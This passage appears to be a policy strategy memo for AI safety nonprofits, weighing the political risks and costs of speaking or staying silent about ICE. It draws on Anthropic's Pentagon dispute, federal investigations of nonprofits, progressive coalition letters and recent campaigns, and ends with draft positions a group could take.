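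The appeals court agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and that the government had acted against the company, but saw "no causal connection" between the two. It decided that Hegseth was responding to the failure of the contract talks. It also accepted his finding that Anthropic posed a security risk because the company trained the model and could in theory change it through updates.

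If the appeals court is right that the dispute came from failed contract talks, the case should worry a nonprofit very little, because it has no contract to negotiate. But if Lin is right, the administration was willing to punish an organisation for criticising it in public, and a group that condemns ICE would also be publicly criticising the administration.

OpenAI's experience suggests that limits on surveillance were not enough on their own to provoke the administration. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the Pentagon's threats on television and suggested his company shared Anthropic's limits. Soon after Hegseth's announcement, he said OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Altman, the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But the terms may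 have been weaker than Anthropic's. Altman also said the Pentagon already reflected these principles "in law and policy", which is close to the "all lawful purposes" standard Anthropic had rejected.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it mattered | Evidence that it mattered less |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing surveillance work for law enforcement, including ICE | Officials complained about it in September 2025 | They described hostility, not a penalty, and the February dispute was with the Pentagon |
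| Insisting on limits for domestic surveillance and weapons | The contract talks failed over these limits | OpenAI says it obtained both |
| Criticising the administration in public | Comments by Trump and Hegseth, and the Pentagon's internal memo | The appeals court found no causal connection |
| Opposing preemption and supporting AI regulation | Officials were already hostile over preemption, and Sacks attacked the company over regulation | The reasons reported from both rulings concern the contract and Anthropic's criticism |

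The record doesn't show how much of the administration's response was due to Anthropic's limit on surveillance and how much to its limit on weapons, because Anthropic defended both in the same negotiations. The appeals court said that tensions came to a head when an Anthropic executive raised concerns about Claude's use in a military mission overseas, which suggests that military uses worried the Pentagon at least as much as surveillance did. Immigration enforcement was not reported as a factor in February, and ICE was just one of the three agencies mentioned the previous September. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the administration would treat a statement on ICE, but it shows how far officials may go once they consider an organisation an opponent.

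### How members of Congress reacted

O'Brien and Toropin report that members of both parties raised concerns about the Pentagon's approach, but they don't name any of them, so a group can't tell from the report whether any of the 18 persuadable Republicans objected. Mark Warner of Virginia, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was more openly critical, asking whether "careful analysis or political considerations" had driven the decision. His question about the administration's motives doesn't show that he endorsed Anthropic's limits.

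Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led a Pentagon AI project that Google employees protested, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". A Republican who wanted to defend the company could have cited him without siding with Democrats.

Republicans' later actions are more informative. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin backed the FRONTIER Act in July, five months after Trump's order. The bill was not Anthropic's and would impose duties on the company, so their support is weak evidence of what they thought of the dispute. But the administration's attack on the best-known safety-minded developer did not make AI safety too risky for them.

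### Attacks on AI safety groups that have nothing to do with ICE

Trump and his advisers already attack the AI safety movement, mostly over regulation. In September 2026 Axios reported on a White House memo against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time and whose donors fund much AI safety work. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that the memo called the movement alarmist, "globalist" and sectarian. Official Pentagon accounts posted slogans such as "Americanism, not effective altruism".

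Sacks has said that organisations tied to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI rules, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). An Economist editorial, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, attributes the attacks to the administration's fear that the movement will hold back AI. If that is right, a frontier-risk group would draw attacks even if it never mentioned immigration.

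Humans First, the conservative group whose letter asked Trump to require testing of AI models, is a useful test case because it appealed to Trump's own supporters. Sacks still called it "a censorship power play" when he shared an investigation by The Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to the movement. The newsletter, citing NBC News, says that Center for AI Safety staff founded Humans First, and it presents the group as a left-wing operation in disguise. It objects to the group's funding and support for AI regulation.

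Silence about ICE did not protect Humans First from Sacks, and it would probably not protect other groups either. The White House letter against Utah's HB 286 also suggests this. But The Dossier had to rely on donors and job histories to argue that these groups were "far-left". If the Center for AI Safety had campaigned against ICE, the newsletter would have had much simpler evidence to show Republicans.

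A statement on ICE would therefore probably do little to change the White House's position on a frontier AI bill, since officials already oppose most such bills. It would hurt a group more if the administration were willing to negotiate, as Trump has hinted it may be with the new Congress, because officials could then exclude a group they disliked from the talks.

### Trump's memorandum on political violence

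Investigations are a more serious danger than hostile posts. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after an assassin killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed a national security memorandum known as NSPM-7. *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), its official text, attributes recent attacks to organised campaigns that use "anti-fascism" as a rallying cry. Trump lists "common threads" in this violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and "extremism on migration, race, and gender", but does not define extremism on migration.

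Under the memorandum, investigators are to look beyond the people who commit the violence:

- FBI-led task forces must investigate funders, and the officers and employees of organisations, that sponsor or "aid and abet" the criminal conduct.
- The Treasury must trace the money behind political violence.
- The head of the IRS must ensure that no tax-exempt organisation finances it "directly or indirectly", and refer offenders to the Justice Department.

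The memorandum's orders are all limited to what the law permits, and they concern violence, intimidation and related crimes. Publishing a report on Medicaid data is none of these. The memorandum still matters to a group that does so, because Trump presents some views on migration as a sign of where to look for violence, and an investigation can harm a group even if it finds no crime.

Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, came closer to naming opposition to ICE. In a December 2025 memo quoted in CBS News' *FBI and IRS to investigate nonprofit groups for domestic terrorism links*, she described domestic terrorists as people who use violence or threats to advance agendas including "opposition to law and immigration enforcement", so opposition alone would not meet her definition. She also asked the FBI to draw up a list of groups. Tom Brzozowski, a former Justice Department counsel on domestic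 terrorism, questioned the legal basis for that list.

### What investigators have done so far

The IRS opened at least four criminal investigations in connection with this work between March and July 2026, according to an internal memo that the New York Times obtained. The targets remain unknown. Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don't Know* notes that the Times saw six of the memo's eight pages and that the other two apparently identified the groups. IRS officials also referred at least four tax-exempt groups for audits.

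Protests against ICE were one focus of this work. After clashes at Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in Newark, IRS officials examined the payment records of people arrested there and of businesses they thought might be funding the protests. Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump's IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026) adds that officials discussed a faster audit process to remove the tax-exempt status of organisations whose leaders had been indicted. IRS lawyers doubted the process was legally sound, and the agency has not adopted it.

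The clearest evidence that lawful criticism can attract government attention comes from Minnesota. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, says in *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* that homeland security agents acting under NSPM-7 infiltrated meetings of anti-ICE activists and compiled dossiers on people whose only apparent offence was exercising their First Amendment rights. FIRE also warns that the administration treats filming ICE agents, or reporting where they are, as "doxxing" (publishing private details to expose someone to harassment). It accepts that some of the IRS cases may involve real crimes.

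The administration denies that it is punishing opinions. The IRS says its criminal investigators are looking for people who "may be funding domestic terrorism or political violence", and the Justice Department has said that its work under NSPM-7 does not infringe freedom of speech. Talking Points Memo knew of no attempt by the IRS to revoke a charity's status for political reasons when it published *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*, its report on the FBI centre that coordinates the work.

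The Treasury may have been preparing to go further. Before the midterms, the New York Post reported that officials were drafting a plan that could take tax-exempt status from left-wing groups, including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock opened an inquiry, according to Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*. They pointed out that federal law bars senior executive officials from asking the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer.

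### Investigations of groups that oppose AI projects

Some organisations that campaign against AI development have come under investigation over alleged ties to China. In June 2026 Republican Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate groups that oppose data centres, which house the computers used for AI. Fox News' *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* reports that he asked whether the groups had violated the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the government. Mizell's (2026) *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers* reports that other Republicans made a similar request in July.

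House Republicans have gone further against a network funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. Three organisations in it, the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, received subpoenas in July after refusing to hand over documents. On 22 September two committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate whether tax-exempt groups had served Chinese interests by fighting data centres. There is evidence of a Chinese influence campaign. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) cites OpenAI's discovery of accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. But OpenAI did not describe ordinary opposition to data centres as foreign-directed.

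In the same month, the Justice Department warned that people who further "the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power" could face criminal liability. The warning named no specific protests, but Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, concluded that it was aimed at opponents of AI. His reading is plausible, but it depends mainly on timing, as Trump had begun posting about a Chinese conspiracy against AI two days before the warning.

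None of these Republicans cited a position on ICE as the reason for investigating AI critics. Cotton, Smith and Moolenaar are not among the 18 persuadable Republicans, so their requests do not show that a group has lost a likely vote.

Frontier-risk groups differ from the Singham network in their politics and funding, but some also have international connections. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who helped develop Skype, is among effective altruism's best-known donors. A nonprofit faces more scrutiny if it has foreign donors or board members, or coordinates its work with people abroad, according to Mondaq's *Government Scrutiny Of Nonprofits Intensifies*. A foreign donation doesn't by itself make a group a foreign agent, but a hostile official could ask about it. A group with such donors should have a lawyer check its legal position whether or not it plans to criticise ICE.

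### How a nonprofit's risks differ from a company's

Anthropic stood to lose contracts and customers. A nonprofit could lose donors and staff time, and in the worst case it could lose its tax-exempt status or its officers could be imprisoned. It also has far less money for lawyers than Anthropic, which could fight in two courts at once while its business grew. A small group might have to give up much of its AI work to answer a single set of subpoenas, even if it had done nothing wrong.

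Groups incur some of these costs before any investigation begins. In Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*, executives of nonprofits that work on immigration, climate and civil rights described hiring lawyers and private security, moving assets overseas and creating new legal entities. House committees had sent hundreds of nonprofits letters threatening their tax-exempt status. One nonprofit learned of its letter only from a press release that named it, because the letter had gone to a junior employee's spam folder.

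A group's risk of investigation probably depends more on what it does and whom it pays than on how strongly it words its criticism. Supporting limits on data brokers should add almost no risk, and a single statement against the IRS transfers would add little, particularly now that courts have ruled against the transfers. The risk is higher if the group joins a long campaign with organisations that protest at ICE facilities, and highest if it funds those protests or helps publish agents' identities. At Delaney Hall, investigators traced money from people arrested at the protests to their possible backers.

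These estimates are judgements, because the identities of the four IRS targets are still secret. If one is a policy group that only published criticism of ICE, a single statement is much riskier than it now appears. If all four paid for violence, a frontier-risk group has little reason to worry.

Part of the threat will shrink in January, when Democrats take over the House and Smith and Moolenaar lose their chairmanships and the subpoena power that comes with them. Democratic chairs will be able to demand the names of the groups that the IRS has investigated. But the FBI and the IRS will still answer to Trump, and NSPM-7 will remain in force unless he or a later president withdraws it or a court blocks it.

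## Estimate what silence costs with progressive allies

A frontier-risk group that says nothing about ICE avoids most of the risks with Republicans and the administration, but progressive organisations may resent its silence. Many of them defended state AI laws in 2025 and campaigned against ICE in 2026. They signed public letters in both campaigns, so anyone can count the overlap.

### Who helped to defend state AI laws

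Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised two letters against preemption. In May, more than 140 organisations signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which asked House leaders to drop the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In November, when Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill, about 255 signed *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025).

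The signers included unions, consumer advocates, environmental campaigners, musicians, school associations and parents who had lost children. Encode signed both letters, Americans for Responsible Innovation signed the first, and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the second. Most of the harms in the letters are ones AI is already causing, such as chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves. Cyber attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons production appear only at the end of a long list. These allies were defending state frontier AI laws along with many other laws, and few of them work mainly on catastrophic risk.

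In a separate campaign in June 2025, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, led over 50 groups in asking senators to remove the AI moratorium, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

It is hard to know how much these letters achieved. A few dissenting Republicans had doomed the moratorium before the 99–1 vote, and governors and conservative activists probably influenced them more than Greenpeace did. Progressive allies should matter more from January, when Democrats will chair the committees.

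### How many of them also campaign against ICE

In January 2026, 49 organisations signed Fight for the Future's *Congressional Letter* (2026) on ICE's surveillance. They asked Congress to block any DHS funding bill that included money for ICE. Failing that, they wanted a moratorium on ICE's purchase and use of surveillance technology, including licence plate readers, data brokers' databases and face recognition.

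Only six of the 49 had signed the November letter on AI: Access Now, Fight for the Future, NTEN, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, UltraViolet and X-Lab. All but NTEN had also signed the May letter. Most of the other 43 were local or had little to do with AI policy.

The overlap is larger in three broader letters from the same winter. In the table, sister organisations, such as UltraViolet and UltraViolet Action, count as one.

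| Organiser and date in 2026 | Main request to Congress | Signers | Signers of the November AI letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU and others, 14 January | No extra money for ICE, and limits on its arrests | Several hundred | 29 |
| Fight for the Future, 19 January | No money for ICE, or none for its surveillance | 49 | 6 |
| Detention Watch Network and others, 27 January | No money for ICE or Border Patrol | 1,025 | At least 36 |
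| Leadership Conference, 12 February | Limits on DHS's surveillance and use of data | 27 | 12 |

About 55 of the 255 organisations on the November letter signed at least one of the four. The other 200 or so, nearly 80%, include Common Sense Media, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and most of the parents' groups. Some of them may dislike what ICE does, but they have not made opposing it part of their work.

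The organisations that signed both kinds of letter are among the most powerful, though. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has about two million members, signed the ACLU's letter (2026), the Leadership Conference's letter and Detention Watch Network's *No funds for ICE and Border Patrol* (2026). The American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen each signed two of the three. Losing SEIU would hurt a frontier-risk group more than losing 50 small allies.

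None of the main frontier-risk groups was among the national signers of any of the four letters. Their allies could have noticed their absence that winter, when anger at ICE was greatest.

### How silence could lose their support

Not signing a letter is much less noticeable than making a statement. An ally would have to look for the group's name among hundreds, unless it had asked the group to sign. Once asked, the group can no longer stay silent by default, because refusing to sign is also a response.

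An ally that does notice the silence could conclude that the group is indifferent to people AI is already harming, that it accepts what ICE is doing, or that it is protecting its Republican votes. The first two conclusions would damage the relationship. The third might annoy the ally, but experienced lobbyists at a union or consumer group make similar calculations themselves.

An ally that draws one of the harsher conclusions can refuse to sign the group's next letter, or sign it but not ask its members to call Congress. It would do the most damage by telling a Democratic committee chair that other AI bills matter more. Committees have time for only a few bills, so this could delay a frontier AI bill by a year even if the ally never opposed it. In January, committees will have plenty of bills to choose from, on subjects such as chatbots for children, data centres, jobs and surveillance. NDTV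 Profit reports that dozens of Democrats won in November on anti-tech platforms and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

The group is less likely to lose Democratic votes, and it would have to replace each one it lost with a Republican vote. A Democratic senator seems very unlikely to vote against safety plans for AI developers because some of the bill's supporters had not mentioned ICE. Democrats have a stronger reason to vote yes, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group that signed both 2025 AI letters, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of those voters than of the AI industry's spending.

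### What the campaigners against ICE want

A mild statement might not win back allies who were angry about silence. The signers of Fight for the Future's letter dismissed calls for body cameras, better identification and training as "milquetoast". Nine days later the organisation led another letter, which it described in *Body cameras are a hands-free killing tool for ICE* (2026), against a funding package that included body cameras. Its campaigns director, Reem Suleiman, said ICE "has no place in our country". A group that supported only limits on data brokers would still be far from that position.

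The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights offers more common ground. Its *Civil Rights Letter to Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee* (2026) is addressed to Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chair and one of the six persuadable Republican senators, and quotes his warning about a "police state". The signers opposed more money for ICE but also asked for independent audits of DHS's surveillance technology, with public results. Frontier-risk groups could support that request, since they want AI developers audited the same way.

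So far these campaigners have directed their anger at people with votes or contracts. After the House passed ICE's funding in January, Fight for the Future (2026) named the seven Democrats who had supported it, but did not list the organisations that had not signed its letter. A frontier-risk group whose political arm funded one of those Democrats' campaigns might therefore face more anger than a group that stayed quiet.

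### What critics want from AI safety groups

Some critics on the left do address the AI safety movement directly, but mostly to call it insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* collects several of their complaints. Alex McCoy leads work with the left at Humans First, the group whose conservative supporters asked Trump to require testing of AI models. He argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

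Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people who make AI safety videos, says that "if brown people don't have a voice", nobody in the field will produce a solution that benefits him. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners need "side roads" through the subjects people already care about. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil".

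These criticisms suggest that frontier-risk groups start with little goodwill on the left, but they don't show that silence about ICE is the reason, because none of the critics mentions it. McCoy comes closest by including surveillance in his list, but he wants the movement to join other people's campaigns in general. A group could address much of his criticism by working with unions on job losses and with parents on chatbots, without taking a position on immigration.

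Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the movement should not try to become popular. In his view, its best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a campaign that took on everyone's concerns would drop extinction risk from its bills. Transformer points out that the public already ranks that risk last among its worries about AI, so the subject may need a coalition to get into a bill. McCoy and Leicht disagree mainly about whether legislators respond more to experts or to organised voters. The research on committees supports McCoy at the stage when a chair decides which bills to take up, since varied coalitions did better there.

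Critics often accuse companies of complicity with ICE. Irna Landrum, a Minneapolis resident who campaigns on AI for Kairos Fellows, wrote one of the angriest accusations, *How ICE Uses AI to Automate Authoritarianism* (2026). It names Palantir, Amazon, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis as suppliers of ICE's data and computing, but does not mention AI safety groups. No prominent critic appears to have accused a frontier-risk group of complicity in ICE's surveillance, although someone might if the group took money from one of those suppliers.

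### The argument against staying out of politics

Some effective altruists think their movement loses too much by staying out of party politics. They argue that when respected people never discuss the government in public, everyone else concludes that it can't matter much. Funders then pay for little political research, and the movement plans as if the federal government were operating normally. For example, the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid surprised many people who work on global health. Newcomers who look for political discussion and find none may also decide that the movement is foolish.

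The people who make this argument say most of the movement should stay nonpartisan, while some individuals speak openly and others work inside each party. They would like AI safety to have known Republicans and known Democrats, as the crypto industry does. They admit this is difficult because the movement has far more people on one side than the other.

Common objections to speaking out are that a political statement can make enemies, frighten donors and divide the movement. Charities also face legal limits, though these are narrower than people often assume. They may not support or oppose a candidate, but they may criticise an agency's actions.

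This argument supports studying ICE more than it supports issuing a statement about it. A group can pay someone to follow what the government does with AI, and discuss the findings with its staff, without publishing a position. But a group that stays silent may also lose some of its own people. One effective altruist called the movement's avoidance of politics "massively alienating", and losing a good lobbyist for that reason may hurt a group more than losing an ally's signature. Nobody seems to have counted how many people feel this way.

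### Alex Bores and the Palantir advertisements

Opponents of AI regulation used ICE as a campaign issue against Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the AI industry, spent about $8 million against him, and Public First, which supports AI regulation, spent $15 million for him.

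Bores used to work for Palantir. In January a committee affiliated with Leading the Future spent $326,000 on an advertisement that said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* reports that his time at the company overlapped with its ICE contract. The committee could attack him without mentioning AI regulation, which many Democratic voters liked.

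In a cease-and-desist letter to the committee, Bores called the claims false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. He also said he left Palantir because of its work for ICE, although City & State notes that the controversy began well before he left. His campaign pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was reportedly among the network's donors. A spokesman for the network replied that Lonsdale had given to its Republican committee, not the one attacking Bores.

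Bores lost on 23 June, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Several other things could explain a gap of that size:

- The winner, Micah Lasher, had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul and from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, who had both employed him.
- Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.
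- Lasher represented the west side of the district and Bores the east side, as Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* notes, so each had a local base.
- Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, finished third with about 11%, more than twice the gap between the leaders.

Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. No published poll appears to have measured how many voters believed the advertisement or changed their minds because of it. The network also attacked him over donations from Palantir employees and support from rival committees, so it isn't clear how much of the $8 million it spent linking him to ICE.

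This case is about association with ICE rather than silence, since Bores had spoken out. He joined a protest against immigration enforcement in September 2025 and later called for the abolition of ICE, as had most of his rivals. His opponents still used his old job against him, and speaking out could not set him apart from Lasher, who joined the protests in Minneapolis in January. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the city's best-known progressive, stayed out of the race, according to *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat* (Strauss, 2026).

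The primary does show that opponents of AI regulation consider a link to ICE damaging among Democrats and will pay to publicise one. A frontier-risk group should therefore check whether its donors, board members or senior staff have worked on enforcement surveillance contracts. If any have, it can prepare an honest answer before an opponent raises the issue.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a planned $25 million donation after the race, when OpenAI employees objected.

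### Scott Wiener's two laws

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, spoke out against ICE while getting frontier AI legislation passed. As a state senator he wrote SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and SB 627, which bans law enforcement officers, including federal agents, from wearing masks on duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2025, SB 53 on the 29th (Matsui, 2025). In November 2026 Wiener won a seat in the US House with help from Public First.

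His career is good evidence that a politician can lead on both subjects in a Democratic stronghold, but it provides very little evidence about Republicans. Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of California's legislature, so SB 53 would have become law even if every Republican had voted against it because of SB 627.

Republicans' votes on SB 53 would be more useful if compared with their votes on SB 1047, Wiener's stricter frontier AI bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, before the mask law existed. If the same Republicans supported SB 1047 and then opposed the milder SB 53, Wiener's work on ICE would be one possible reason. National politics also changed between the two votes, so a group would still need to ask those legislators why they switched.

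Wiener will face a harder test in Congress, where Republicans who know him for the mask law may see any frontier AI bill he sponsors as a progressive project. His sponsorship could help the bill with progressive allies who dislike silence on immigration surveillance, but the bill might need a Republican co-sponsor with equally strong credentials.

### Allies who cooperate without agreeing on immigration

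The May 2025 letter is unusually good evidence that allies can treat AI legislation and immigration as separate subjects. The House had put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the same law that gave DHS some $170 billion for immigration enforcement. The National Immigration Law Center, which defends immigrants' rights, still joined Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation in signing a letter that opposed only the AI clause and did not address the enforcement money. The signers acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill.

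That was eight months before the killings in Minneapolis, and the center might be less patient now. But several organisations that signed the ICE letters that winter were still working on AI laws in the summer. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) lists SEIU, Public Citizen, Common Cause and UltraViolet Action among the signers of a letter on 18 June. Demand Progress organised that letter, so it doesn't show that they would do a favour for a frontier-risk group that had stayed silent about ICE.

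The letter's signers also objected to a frontier AI proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, because of its three-year freeze on state laws. A frontier-risk group that endorsed the draft for its safety duties would have openly opposed SEIU and Public Citizen on a bill they cared about. There is far more evidence that progressives will fight over preemption than that they will punish groups for staying silent about ICE.

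Bipartisan cooperation also continues. *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* (MacKenzie, Americans for Responsible Innovation) reports that more than 290 state lawmakers from both parties signed a letter against adding preemption to the defence bill. Many of the signers must disagree about ICE. Public First supported both Wiener and Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who helped found the House AI safety caucus.

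All this evidence has the same weakness, because signatures show only who joined. A progressive ally could reduce its help by no longer returning calls, or by sending a junior employee instead of a senior one, without anyone outside the two organisations knowing.

### A rough estimate for each kind of silence

Nobody has measured how much silence harms a group's relations with progressive allies, so these estimates are judgements based on the letters and the critics' complaints. The last row covers more than silence, but a group that monitored only its public statements could overlook that risk.

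| Situation | What progressive allies would probably infer | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The group works mainly with parents, artists and schools | Nothing, since few of these allies campaign on ICE | Close to none |
| It never mentions ICE, and no ally asks it to | That it works on one subject | Small |
| An ally asks it to sign a letter on ICE, and it declines but explains why | That it is protecting Republican votes | Small to moderate |
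| It ignores several such requests | That it is indifferent to people AI is harming now | Moderate |
| It takes money from a company that supplies ICE, or campaigns for a politician who voted to fund ICE | That it is complicit | Large |

The third row is the least certain because a civil-liberties group that has spent a year fighting ICE may find the explanation insulting, while an ally that has lost Republican support over its own second cause may sympathise. Only a handful of organisations on both lists have enough influence to affect a bill in Congress, so the AI group can easily find out. Before the next letter arrives, it could ask SEIU, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the Leadership Conference what they expect from it.

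## Choose what to say and where to stop

An ally, a journalist or a Republican aide may ask a frontier-risk group about ICE at any time, and the group will answer better if its board has already agreed on a one-sentence answer. The table gives a draft sentence for each of six options, from saying nothing to opposing the agency.

| Option | Draft sentence | Who would accept it | Who would object | What the group has to do next |
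|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | "We don't have a comment on that." | Most Republicans, and allies who don't work on immigration | Allies who asked for a signature, and some staff | Decide again at every request |
| Published rule | "We take no position on immigration policy or enforcement, whichever party is in office." | Republican offices, and lobbyists who face the same choice | Civil-liberties groups that see ICE's tools as an AI problem | Turn down requests from the right as well |
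| General rule on AI surveillance | "No agency, under any president, should use AI to analyse bulk data on people in the United States without a judge's approval." | Libertarian Republicans and most civil-liberties groups | Supporters of the intelligence agencies in both parties | Say whether the rule covers ICE |
| One data transfer | "The IRS should give ICE a taxpayer's address only when the request meets the conditions in the tax code." | Civil-liberties groups, and Republicans who care most about tax privacy | Most Republican voters, and campaigners who oppose lawful transfers too | Follow the court cases and correct the statement if the law changes |
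| One company's contract | "ICE should not use Thomson Reuters' monitoring service until an independent auditor publishes its error rate." | Privacy groups and some critics of government waste | The company, ICE's supporters, and campaigners who want the contract cancelled | Apply the same test to other suppliers, including AI developers |
| Opposition to ICE | "Congress should abolish ICE." | The organisations campaigning to defund it | Nearly all Republican legislators and some Democrats | Take a side on every bill that funds DHS |

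### No comment and a published rule

Neither of the first two options affects ICE, but a published rule is easier to defend. A group can point to a rule it published before anyone asked for its support. If it instead refuses requests one at a time, it can't prove that it would have refused a conservative ally too.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has a rule headed "No partisan politics" because AI safety is "not that partisan (yet)" and the group wants to keep it that way. But the rule doesn't list any subjects to avoid, and PauseAI also welcomes people who worry about AI's effects on democracy. A member could reasonably argue that ICE's face scans are one such effect.

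The LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends "no institutional opinions on anything that isn't the asteroid", meaning AI risk. This leaves the same gap, because people who fear an AI-enabled dictatorship think government surveillance is part of that risk. The draft in the table avoids the argument by naming immigration.

A group that relies on such a rule has to follow it even when that means turning down a conservative partner who wants its support for AI at the border, or asking its best-known staff not to post about ICE.

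The reason a group gives for staying quiet also matters. In 2026 the organisers of an effective altruism conference in San Francisco reportedly refused to host sessions on democracy, citing tax-law limits on charities, although those limits allow discussion of policy. One critic called them cowardly and said that admitting fear would have earned more respect. A group that stays quiet to protect Republican votes should therefore tell its close allies so in private instead of blaming tax law.

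### What frontier-risk groups have already said

Several of these groups already use the third option. They have spoken about government surveillance but rarely about ICE.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised the company and called "domestic mass surveillance of US citizens" a red line. He asked legislators to write that limit into law but did not mention immigration (Future of Life Institute, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum*, 2026).

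Three weeks later the institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI joined 130 other organisations in a letter to the leaders of Congress. The letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), mainly calls for closing the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to seize. The signers worried that agencies would feed such data into AI systems. They did not name ICE, and they asked for protection for "people in the United States".

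Americans for Responsible Innovation signed similar letters in June. Rocco's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* describes their two demands as closing the data broker loophole and requiring a warrant to read Americans' communications. The House version (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) does not mention ICE or immigration either.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI went furthest in his February article for RealClearWire, where he objected to ICE tracking "U.S. citizens and non-citizens alike". In effect, he applied a general rule to ICE without taking a side on deportation.

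No persuadable Republican appears to have criticised any of these groups for their statements. Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin backed the FRONTIER Act four months after the March letter. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led more than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and right in asking the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Cooperation across the parties therefore continued, but Republican offices may not have noticed the surveillance letters.

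A general rule can also annoy critics of ICE if a group uses it to avoid the subject. In February the Guardian reported that the data ICE stores on Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than tripled in six months, to nearly 1,400 terabytes. Microsoft replied that its terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was doing any. Common Dreams' *Americans Agree* dismissed this as "a terms-of-service claim and a profession of ignorance". Microsoft earns money from ICE, so it deserves more suspicion than a nonprofit, but a group with a general rule shouldn't vouch for ICE's compliance either.

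When someone asks whether the rule covers ICE, the group could say, "Yes, it covers every agency. We take no position on who should be deported." If the group refuses to answer, allies may conclude that the rule has a secret exception.

### "Citizens", "Americans" and "people in the United States"

The groups' statements protect different people. The man in the hospital example, who has no legal status, shows the difference.

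| Wording | Who used it in 2026 | Does it cover him? |
|---|---|---|
| "US citizens" | Tegmark, in February | No |
| "Americans" | Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners, in June | Unclear, but most readers would say no |
| "People in the United States" | The Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and others, in March | Yes |

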